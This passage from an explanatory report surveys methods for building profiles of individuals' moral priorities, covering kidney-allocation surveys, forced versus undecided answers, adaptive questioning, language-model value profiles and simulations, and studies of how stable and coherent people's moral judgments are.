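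Lexicographic rules correctly predicted 62 percent of the answers held back for testing, compared with 64 percent for logistic regression and decision trees and 64 or 65 percent for neural networks. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that the simple rules may do comparably well because people use rules like them. That is possible, but none of the models did very well, and 30 answers may be too few to tell them apart. The best lexicographic rule for each person matched 79.8 percent of that person's answers on average. This is less impressive than it sounds because there were 645,120 possible rules to fit to each set of 30 answers, since seven features can be put in 5,040 orders and each feature can favour high or low values.

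A lexicographic rule and a weighted sum can also produce identical choices. Suppose three features each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and their weights are 9, 3 and 1. A one-step advantage on the first feature adds nine points, while the other two features together can add at most eight. The weighted sum therefore always favors the patient with the higher value on the first feature unless the patients tie on it, as the lexicographic rule does.

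Mohsin and colleagues also asked people to rate the importance of each feature from 0 to 10. The order of these ratings agreed only moderately with the best-fitting rule. The average rank correlation was 0.37, which means that about two-thirds of the pairs of features were in the same order. People gave income and gender low ratings, but many of the fitted rules put these features before the chances of survival. Lexicographic rules built from the ratings matched 65.2 percent of the answers. The researchers concluded that asking people to judge cases is probably a better way to learn their priorities than asking for ratings.

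That conclusion depends on comparing 65.2 percent with 79.8 percent, and the higher figure comes from rules chosen to fit those same answers. On new answers, the fitted models were only 62 to 65 percent accurate. The researchers used the answers to decide whether high or low values of each feature should count in an option's favour, which made predictions from the ratings slightly more accurate. Even so, people's own ratings seem to have predicted about as well as any of the fitted models.

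### Finding interactions nobody thought of

Nobody can list in advance every threshold and interaction that might matter in 26 million possible Moral Machine dilemmas. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed searching for them with a method called scientific regret minimization, which they applied to the Moral Machine data. The analyst fits a simple, readable model and a flexible one, such as a neural network, to the same large dataset. They look for the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most, work out what those dilemmas have in common, add that feature to the simple model and repeat.

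When each dilemma has few answers, the largest gaps between the simple model's predictions and people's actual answers are mostly due to chance. If the simple model correctly gives a group a 30 percent chance of being spared, and three visitors see that dilemma, all three will spare the group about 3 percent of the time. The flexible model learns from many similar dilemmas, so chance affects its predictions less, which makes them a better comparison for finding what the simple model misses. If the flexible model gave child jaywalkers a much better chance of being spared than the simple model did, for example, the analyst could add a term that counts jaywalking only against adults.

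The method needs an enormous number of answers, so it is more useful for finding interactions in a population than for finding one person's rules. An analyst could then add these interactions as features to models of individuals, although each one adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers from that person.

### The case for a simple model

The weighted sum is a strong choice for predicting more answers of the same kind. It needs fewer answers than most flexible models, anyone can inspect it, and it did almost as well as the alternatives on real kidney data. People's own descriptions of their rules aren't always a better guide, as Hoffman found with the counselling psychologist.

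The choice of model matters more when an analyst applies a profile to cases unlike those in the survey. Suppose the analyst fits a weight for dependents using patients who have at most two, then has to score a patient with six. A weighted sum gives that patient three times the bonus of a patient with two, while an "any or none" rule gives both patients the same bonus. Both models may fit the survey answers, so the analyst should ask the respondent about such patients before applying the profile to them.

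### Priorities about a whole policy

Some priorities concern the pattern across many decisions, so they don't clearly imply what to choose in any one decision. Three of the kidney interviewees opposed using facts such as criminal records, partly because this could worsen existing biases. Flanigan and Si show why pairwise comparisons can miss such concerns completely.

In their model, a person has several priorities, and each one ranks whole policies, meaning complete rules for deciding every case. Suppose a hospital will allocate two kidneys, each to a patient from either the north or the south of a city. Maria mostly wants the two districts to get equal shares. When an analyst asks who should get the first kidney, the answer that promotes equal shares depends on the other kidney:

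| Other kidney goes to | First kidney to the north | First kidney to the south |
|---|---|---|
| North | Unequal | Equal |
| South | Equal | Unequal |

If she doesn't know where the other kidney will go, the two rows cancel out. Her main priority gives her no reason to choose either patient, so any slight preference will decide. Suppose she gives 95 percent of the weight to equal shares and 5 percent to favouring the north, where she grew up. She favours the north in both comparisons, and the analyst infers a policy that always favours the north. Suppose also that a policy scores 1 on equality if the shares are equal and 0 otherwise, and that its score for the north is the north's share of the kidneys. By her own weights, the equal policy is then worth 0.975 and the inferred policy 0.05.

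Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly, as this one does, no number of pairwise comparisons about single cases can reveal its weight. A priority that cancels out only partly can be misleading in another way. If Maria cared only about shares and wanted 55 percent of the kidneys to go to the north, sending both to the south would miss her target by a little more than sending both to the north, so she would lean north in every case. A standard model could fit her answers perfectly and recommend sending all the kidneys to the north.

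These results depend on an assumption about how people answer when they don't know the rest of the policy. A real respondent might assume that the other kidneys go mostly to the north, and choose the south to compensate. The analyst would then misread her in the opposite direction. Asking what share of kidneys each district should get would avoid the problem, but a survey that only compares pairs of patients can't include that question.

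### What forced answers do to the weights

Priorities can also conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si add up the support for each option separately, instead of keeping only the difference. Suppose Maria gives children a weight of 0.55 and years of life a weight of 0.45. Patient A is far ahead on children and patient B is equally far ahead on years, so the support is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The total is large but the two sides are close, so she is in conflict. If both gaps were a tenth as large, the support would be 0.055 and 0.045, and she would be indifferent because neither choice matters much to her.

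In a forced choice, she has to pick someone anyway. With the amount of randomness that Flanigan and Si use, a standard model predicts that she will pick A 73 percent of the time when her priorities conflict. If she instead always follows her most important priority in these cases, she will pick A every time, and the analyst will overestimate how much children matter to her.

Flanigan and Si simulated this with 40 sets of true weights on five features. The analyst's software assumed a standard model, but the simulated people followed one of three habits when undecided. The table shows the share of available value lost by using the learned weights to choose among five candidates, with value measured by the person's true weights.

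| Habit when undecided | Effect on the weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | Errors in no consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the top priority | Top weight too high by 0.13 on average | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | Weights shifted towards one's own features | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible error. Forced answers therefore made the profile considerably less accurate. They had little effect on the typical decision but occasionally led to a very bad choice.

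Some evidence suggests that real people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in the transcripts of the kidney interviews for 18 of the 20 participants, 8 of whom showed them in at least two of the three comparisons. The researchers counted hedging and self-correction as signs, so this doesn't mean that 18 people would have refused to choose.

### Letting people say "undecided"

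In 2021, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues published several models of indecision. Participants in their kidney experiments often chose "undecided" when they had that option. As Flanigan and Si describe them, the models start with a score for each option. A person might be undecided because the scores are close, because neither option is desirable enough, or because both are very desirable. Flanigan and Si's model differs mainly because it attributes indecision to the person's competing priorities instead of to two overall scores.

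An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice. Suppose Maria has only two priorities, children and years of life, and the patients are equally far apart on both. Ignoring randomness, a forced choice of the patient with children shows only that children have more than 50 percent of the weight. Now suppose she can answer "undecided" and does so whenever the difference in support is less than a quarter of the total. An undecided answer then shows that the weight on children is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, a range half as wide as the one from the forced choice. A definite choice of the patient with children also becomes more informative, because it shows that the weight is above 62.5 percent.

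In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, software that used the undecided answers needed about 25 questions to reduce the total error in the weights below 0.05, where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even though the simulated people who were forced to choose answered exactly as the standard model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers was worse than forcing a choice, with an error of 0.34, because it removes the cases where the priorities are closely balanced. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. Forced choices worked better only when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything.

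Flanigan and Si warn that real people may report indecision less accurately than their simulated respondents, whose only errors were random. A tired person, for example, may press "undecided" to avoid thinking. Their software also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and they expect the gains could be smaller with questions picked at random.

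## Choosing the next question and using people's own words

Analysts can often learn more from a respondent by asking better questions rather than more questions. Flanigan and Si's software chose each question based on how much its answer was likely to reveal, and other researchers have tested that idea on simulated and real respondents. Analysts can also let people describe what they care about in their own words. Language models can turn these descriptions into predictions, but it is hard to tell how much of a prediction comes from the person and how much from the model.

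### What a question is worth

Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, works in a loop. The software starts with a probability for each possible profile of the respondent. It calculates how useful each candidate question would be and asks the most useful one. Then it uses the answer to update the probabilities and chooses the next question the same way.

A common measure of usefulness is expected information gain, which is how much an answer will reduce the analyst's uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a set of profiles that each have some probability p, it is

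H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With two equally likely profiles, H is 1 bit. If one of them is certain, H is 0. The expected gain from a question is

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Suppose an analyst has narrowed Maria's profile to two of the earlier versions, ten points per child or ten points for having any children, and considers them equally likely. Maria has a 90 percent chance of giving the answer that the correct profile predicts.

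| Patient A | Patient B | Points per child | Any children | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 children, 10 years | 0 children, 10 years | A | A | 0 bits |
| 3 children, 10 years | 1 child, 12 years | A | B | 0.53 bits |

The profiles agree on the first question, so either answer leaves them equally likely. They disagree on the second, so if Maria picks A, the probability that she counts every child rises to 90 percent, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. If she picks B, the probability of the other profile rises by the same amount. Another question of this kind would add only 0.21 bits of information, because the analyst would already be fairly sure which profile fits her.

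A simpler adaptive rule picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict with the current model. This can waste questions, because an unpredictable answer may reveal nothing about a person's principles. If the two patients were identical, for example, Maria would have to choose at random, and her choice would fit both profiles equally well.

### When early answers mislead

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compares both rules with asking random questions. The researchers simulated 50 people in each set-up, giving each person random weights on 3 to 15 features. Each person answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum to the answers and tested its predictions on 1,000 new comparisons. When people's weights stayed fixed and their answers had no noise, both adaptive rules learned faster than random questioning. The researchers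 then broke three assumptions that adaptive methods usually make.

These methods assume that preferences are stable. Some simulated people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions, for example by starting to ignore everything except their most important feature. With five features, the information-gain rule often recovered and did better than random questioning, sometimes within ten questions of the change. With ten features and a late or drastic change, both adaptive rules often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. Outdated answers harm any method, but in an adaptive survey they also determine which questions come next. If the software has inferred that Maria ignores years of life, it may rarely test that inference again, so it will be slow to detect a change if she starts to care about them.

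Adaptive methods also assume that the analyst has chosen the right kind of model. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, some let one feature change the importance of another, and some considered facts that the survey left out. The further their judgments departed from a weighted sum of the features, the less adaptive questions helped. For people who followed if-then rules about only a few features, adaptive questions did about as well as random ones or worse. This makes sense because the best question for deciding between two weighted sums may not help reveal that someone isn't using a weighted sum.

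The third assumption is that noise is limited, but the source of the noise mattered as much as the amount. The information-gain rule beat random questioning even at high noise levels when people had fixed weights and only their final choices were noisy. But when the weights varied from one question to the next, neither adaptive rule did better than random questioning at almost every noise level.

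An analyst who expects one of these problems can partly correct for it, for instance by giving the earliest answers less influence or by allowing features to interact. The researchers also suggest comparing adaptive methods with a fixed set of questions that were informative about earlier respondents. A fixed set seems a sensible default for moral surveys, because a person's unsettled first answers can't affect which questions they are asked later.

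### Adaptive questions about hospital beds

Testing on real respondents is harder because nobody knows their true weights. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, therefore asked people which of two final recommendations they preferred. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to imagine working in May 2020 at a hospital with too few critical-care beds for its COVID-19 patients.

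Participants compared policies for allocating the beds. The team had simulated 25 policies using British data and described each by its results, such as years of life saved and the chance of survival in each of six age groups. Because participants judged whole policies, they could express a concern for equal treatment of age groups, which comparisons between two patients can miss.

The software kept every set of weights that was roughly consistent with a person's answers, and rated each policy by the lowest score that any of those sets gave it. It then asked the question that would most raise this lowest score for the policy it would recommend. It did this instead of maximising information gain, which can lead to different questions. If both of Maria's possible profiles favour the same policy, a question that separates them has a high information gain but doesn't improve the recommendation.

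Each participant answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles in between, and about half of them got the random ones first. The software recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two. Of the 193 people who remained after data cleaning, 94 preferred the policy based on adaptive questions, 61 preferred the one based on random questions, and 38 had no preference. The team describes this as a 21 percent advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by the 155 who had a preference.

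This is good evidence that adaptive questions can improve a recommendation after only ten answers. It's weaker evidence that the profiles are accurate, since a person can like the recommended policy even if several of the fitted weights are wrong. Participants finished the survey in only 6.5 minutes on average, although each policy came with 14 numbers. They had little time to change their minds, so the experiment hardly tested the assumption that preferences are stable.

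### Turning text into a profile

An answer to a two-way choice gives at most one bit of information, however well the analyst chooses the question. If Maria says "I care whether a patient has children, not how many", the analyst learns from one sentence what would otherwise take several comparisons. She might also mention something the survey left out, such as whether the patient cares for an elderly parent. Researchers can collect such text by asking people to explain particular choices, interviewing them at length, or asking them to state their values directly.

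Language models can also write the text themselves, based on a person's choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write a short description of the values that might explain some of a person's past ratings. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from this description alone. One question is whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The second model gives "moral" a probability of 92 percent when the profile emphasises individual liberty, and gives "immoral" 94 percent when the profile puts the collective good first.

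Sorensen and colleagues measure how useful a description is by how much it reduces prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the person. On their four largest datasets, the descriptions retained over 70 percent of the useful information in the original ratings. They were also more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was a very good predictor. They used Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so current models might well do better.

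These results are less relevant to moral profiles than they seem. In the team's only dataset of moral judgments, each "rater" is a value, right or duty, not a person. Predicting what "individual liberty" implies about vaccines is much easier than predicting what a particular person thinks about them, because a person has many values that can conflict. The raters in the other datasets are people, but they rated things like toxic comments, political opinions and chatbot replies.

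Still, respondents can read and correct their profile in this format, which is an important advantage over a list of weights. Sorensen and colleagues compare this process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

### Better than demographics or the average answer?

A model can predict people's answers accurately just because most people give the same answer. It should therefore have to beat two simple methods: predicting the most common answer for everyone, and guessing each person's answer from their demographics.

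Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for roughly two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different information about each person and predicted answers it hadn't seen.

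| Basis for the prediction | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy was still 67.1 percent after the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of the transcript.

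Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had much less success. They gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, then compared its predictions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the model scored 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographics only and 0.734 with no personal information. The full record improved the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people, but only from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20.

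The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still directly revealed the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Park and colleagues also had people play economic games for real money, in which they could be generous or selfish. The interview and survey answers didn't help predict what people did in these games. The average error was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. So text seems to predict opinions on subjects close to those people have discussed, but there is much less reason to trust it on unfamiliar moral questions.

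With enough data on each person, a model can learn individual differences without interviews. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, predicted how 23 trained annotators labelled the moral values expressed in tweets. A model that treated all annotators alike had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. Adding each annotator's general tendency to use each label raised the score to 66.8, and letting the model learn how each annotator read the text raised it to 72.8. But the annotators had labelled an average of roughly 5,000 tweets each, far more than anyone would answer in a survey. They were also identifying the values a tweet expressed, not judging whether anything was right or wrong.

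### Reasons that come after the judgment

People may make up their reasons after judging. Most of Hauser and colleagues' respondents couldn't justify judging two runaway-train cases differently. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, which Ren and colleagues cite, moral judgments arise from intuitions shaped by society and culture. If that is right, a stated reason is often poor evidence of what caused the judgment.

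A person's stated reason may help predict their next judgment even if it doesn't describe how they decided. If Maria explains every choice by mentioning children, and keeps choosing parents, an analyst can use her explanation to predict her next choice. The importance ratings that Mohsin and colleagues collected predicted people's choices about as well as their fitted models did. To test a stated reason fairly, an analyst can check whether adding it to the person's earlier choices improves predictions of new judgments.

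In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test outside morality. People played a six-round game with AI agents and could talk to an agent before deciding whether to cooperate. Eight language models predicted each decision from the player's earlier decisions, with or without the conversation. In rounds where players had announced a decision, adding the conversation hardly changed overall accuracy. It made predictions more accurate when players kept their word and less accurate when they broke it. Players in a game have a reason to bluff, so statements to a researcher may be more reliable, but researchers should check this.

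A value profile written by a language model is always an after-the-fact explanation, because the model sees the ratings first and then looks for values that fit them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may fit equally well and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Letting respondents edit the profile helps, although some may accept it just because it sounds reasonable.

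### The language model's own views

When a model knows little about a person, it tends to fill the gaps with its own typical answers. Park and colleagues measured this by comparing their simulations with a generic one that had no personal information. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic answers 75 percent of the time and the real person's only 61 percent. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64 percent of the time and the person's 73 percent. Detailed information therefore makes a model's default views much less of a problem, at least for survey questions.

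Matching people's average moral verdict can hide these default views. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models judge a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Most of the models roughly reproduced people's ranking of the physician's moral character across versions of the story. But people didn't think the physician who reported the fraud was more motivated by a wish to help others than the one who kept quiet. Every model rated the physician who reported it higher on this motive, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. Telling the models the respondent's age, gender and student status made little difference to their ratings. An analyst who used these models to infer individuals' reasons would probably have attributed the same charitable view of whistleblowers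 to most people.

Older models had other biases too. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), all but one of the models blamed the person who wrote a moral dilemma more than humans did, even when the researchers assigned the models different personas.

Newer models won't necessarily fix the problem. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave many models a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory and found that the more capable ones differed more from a representative human sample. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) had 15 models answer a similar questionnaire in character. How consistently a model answered as the same character depended almost entirely on which company's model family it belonged to. Before relying on a profile, an analyst should at least check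 whether a model from another family produces a similar one.

### COMETH: contexts instead of people

Another way to limit a model's influence is to let it describe the cases but leave the verdicts to people. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues do this in *Morality is Contextual* (2025) with a system called COMETH. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

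A language model first reduces each scenario to its main action. The software then groups scenarios about the same action if people's verdicts split in similar ways, and treats each group as a moral context. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 percent of participants supported the farmer and 18 percent blamed him, and the software put this scenario in a context with about the same level of support. A language model then lists features that the scenarios in a context share, such as an armed attacker, and the software learns how strongly each feature indicates each context. To predict the verdict on a scenario, the software uses the scenario's features to find the most likely context and picks that context's most common verdict.

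COMETH matched the most common human verdict in about 60 percent of scenarios. The same language models matched it in about 30 percent when they judged the scenarios directly, but random guessing among the three options would get about 33 percent right. Two of the three models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well current leading models would do alone. A more demanding comparison would be to predict the most common verdict for each kind of action and ignore the context.

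COMETH models groups of judgments and contexts, and doesn't profile individuals. It can learn that explicit consent makes people more likely to support euthanasia, but not whether consent matters to Maria. Its target is the most common verdict, so it also leaves out the roughly four in ten participants who didn't support the farmer.

The John Templeton Foundation is funding a project that aims to model individuals. The researchers are combining guided audio journals, values questionnaires and each person's decisions in hundreds of dilemmas. They annotate the dilemmas with the features needed to distinguish methods of moral reasoning. They hope to predict a person's choices and show how the person makes them.

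## Whether people give the same answer again

A single answer can't show whether it came from a principle or a passing mood. If Maria picks the patient with children in a close case, she might do so every time or only six times in ten. A model fitted to her answers to many different cases estimates how random her answers are, but it treats everything it can't explain as noise, so firm answers will look erratic if they follow a rule the model can't represent. Repeating a question avoids this problem because a contradiction on an identical case is visible without a model.

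### Six dilemmas, a week apart

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) describes a study by Rehren and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Participants judged the same six dilemmas in three sessions, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one, for instance by pushing a large man in front of a runaway railway car. Participants rated the act on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") through 4 ("neither") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

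Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared 288 people's ratings from the first two sessions. For the average dilemma, 49 percent of participants changed their rating, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, switching between "should" and "should not". The share who switched ranged from 8 to 20 percent across dilemmas, and their ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points on the seven-point scale. The correlation between a dilemma's first and second ratings averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74.

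The switches were spread across participants almost as widely as chance would spread them, rather than coming mostly from a few very erratic people. If every judgment had an independent 14 percent chance of switching, about 40 percent of participants would never have switched on any of the six dilemmas. The actual figure was 46 percent. This switching rate is a problem for studies that use one dilemma to classify people as utilitarians or deontologists, since about one person in seven would get the opposite label a week later.

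Answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to the items on two moral questionnaires. Rehren had expected them to be less stable than answers to other moral questions because the dilemmas are designed to be hard. Earlier studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had found retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for its five scores, and a study of both questionnaires had found 0.46 to 0.75 for the same five scores. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and different gaps between sessions.

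Growing confidence didn't explain the changes either. If people had become surer of their views, their second ratings should have moved towards the ends of the scale. Of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, only 45 percent were towards the end of the scale.

It's unlikely that most of the switches happened because people had thought about the dilemmas and changed their minds for good reasons. Such changes should last, but people who had switched between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again by the third. Scores for open-minded thinking didn't predict who switched. About 16 percent of the 241 people who completed all three sessions said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but they accounted for only 19 percent of the switches between the first two sessions. People don't always know why their judgments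 change, so their reports don't rule out good reasons for the other switches.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Most moral profiles come from pairwise comparisons instead of ratings. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested such comparisons by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second after the researchers excluded anyone who gave fewer than 300 answers.

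The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their most common answer to a repeated question. If Maria picks patient A eight of the ten times she sees the same question, her stability is 80 percent.

This measure makes people seem more consistent than a simple retest does. Two of Maria's ten answers, picked at random, would differ 36 percent of the time. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would score about 62 percent on average, because one patient is usually chosen more often by chance. A 20 percent rate of changed answers on this measure therefore indicates considerably less consistency than a 20 percent rate of switching between two sessions.

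In the second study, three of the repeated comparisons were easy, and nearly everyone agreed on them. Stability was above 99 percent for two of these and 99.0 percent for the third, but between 86 and 88 percent for the three controversial comparisons. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the changed answers. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one controversial case. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the instability either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as did the controversial pairs.

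The best explanation for the changed answers in controversial cases was that these cases were close calls. People changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes an accurate profile harder to build, because the cases that reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another are also those where a single answer is least reliable.

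Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80 percent of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time. One person's judgments in different sessions therefore seemed only slightly more alike than the judgments of different people.

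That comparison exaggerates how changeable people are, because 60 answers aren't enough to fit a precise model. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule without error, the session models agreed only 89 percent of the time. The researchers took the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that real people changed how they decided, but noise could explain some or all of it, because someone with constant weights and noisy answers would also fall short of 89 percent.

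### Stable answers and stable models

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight facts about each patient. Participants completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed at least three valid sessions, so the results describe about a third of those who passed.

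The rate of changed answers is the share of answers that differ from a person's usual answer to a case. It ranged from 6 to 20 percent across the repeated cases. Someone who flipped a coin at each of six showings would have a rate of about 34 percent, so the rate for the least stable case was more than half of what guessing would produce. Answers were again less stable for close calls, and also for people whose fitted models used many features.

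The team also measured model stability, or how far models fitted to one person's answers at different times agree in their predictions. They fitted a weighted sum to each session, had two sessions' models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability is 1 when the models make identical predictions and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For example, if they agree on 85 percent of comparisons and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Model stability tended to be lower when more time passed between sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

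The researchers split people at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How the models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and relied more and more on the top feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complex, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
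| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, whose importance kept shifting |

People with stable answers simplified their approach over time, while people in the last group changed their weights without settling on anything. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this group may have treated each case separately or answered more randomly.

Random clicking seems to me the more likely explanation for much of the last group's behaviour. If somebody clicked at random, the fitted model would spread importance across all eight features, and differently in every session, so that person would appear to have a complex and changing morality. The last group also answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models, which doesn't suggest unusually careful deliberation.

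Instability also made people harder to predict. Models fitted to each person separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In the last group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later answers.

Knowing how stable a person's answers are doesn't reveal which patient they will choose. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of stability to models trained on pooled answers about which patient should get a kidney. The models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, rising in four of six comparisons and falling in two.

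### Inconsistent or incoherent?

A person is inconsistent if they answer the same question differently on different days, and incoherent if their answers to different questions can't all follow from one ranking. A person can be either without being the other.

The usual test of coherence is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Maria decides by years of life unless the gap is under ten, she fails this test because her choices among patients P, Q and R form a cycle. She would still make the same choices every time, so she is consistent even though her preferences are incoherent.

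Noise can make a coherent person look incoherent. Suppose Maria ranks three patients A, B, C but contradicts her own ranking in 20 percent of her answers. If she compares each pair once, her answers will form a cycle 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If she answered at random, they would form one 25 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, almost anyone who makes mistakes will produce some cycles, so counting them isn't a fair test of coherence.

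Repeating each comparison and looking at the percentages helps, but the percentages can still mislead. Suppose Maria puts children first on a third of days, years of life on another third, and waiting time on the rest.

| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Children first | A, B, C |
| Years first | B, C, A |
| Waiting time first | C, A, B |

A person whose ranking of three options changes from day to day can pick A over B on two days out of three, B over C on two out of three, and C over A on two out of three. Her majority choices then form a cycle, even though her ranking is coherent each day.

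There is a test that allows for this. Whenever A beats B and B beats C in a coherent ranking, A must also beat C. If Maria always draws on some coherent ranking, her choice probabilities must therefore satisfy a condition that *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states formally:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the Maria with three kinds of day, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. For the Maria who decides by years unless the gap is small, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so she fails.

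*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* applied tests of this kind to the moral choices of 28 people. Everyone's choices fitted a model in which each person has one coherent ranking and chooses with a lot of noise. They also fitted a model in which a person's ranking varies but is always coherent. A third model, with one ranking and very little noise, performed poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the model with varying rankings.

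Twenty-eight people is a small sample, and fitting a model doesn't prove that it is right. But the result agrees with research on other choices. Regenwetter and Dana found that data from many studies designed to provoke intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes chose 15 times between each of ten pairs of artworks, brands and gambles. Their choices varied, but every patient's choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitive choice.

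If an analyst finds a real cycle, it isn't obvious that the respondent should fix it. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues instead that an apparent cycle is best treated as a mistake, because human intuitions are too error-prone to identify cycles in moral truth even if they exist. For a profile, it would be safer to show the respondent the three choices and ask whether any was a mistake.

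### Trading civilians against soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test of coherence with 1,745 American adults. Participants imagined a war that one country was certain to win. Bombing civilians would end it sooner and save soldiers' lives. In most scenarios, participants could choose a compromise that sacrificed some civilians to save some of the soldiers. They judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake, then judged them all again after the researchers changed whether the civilians supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

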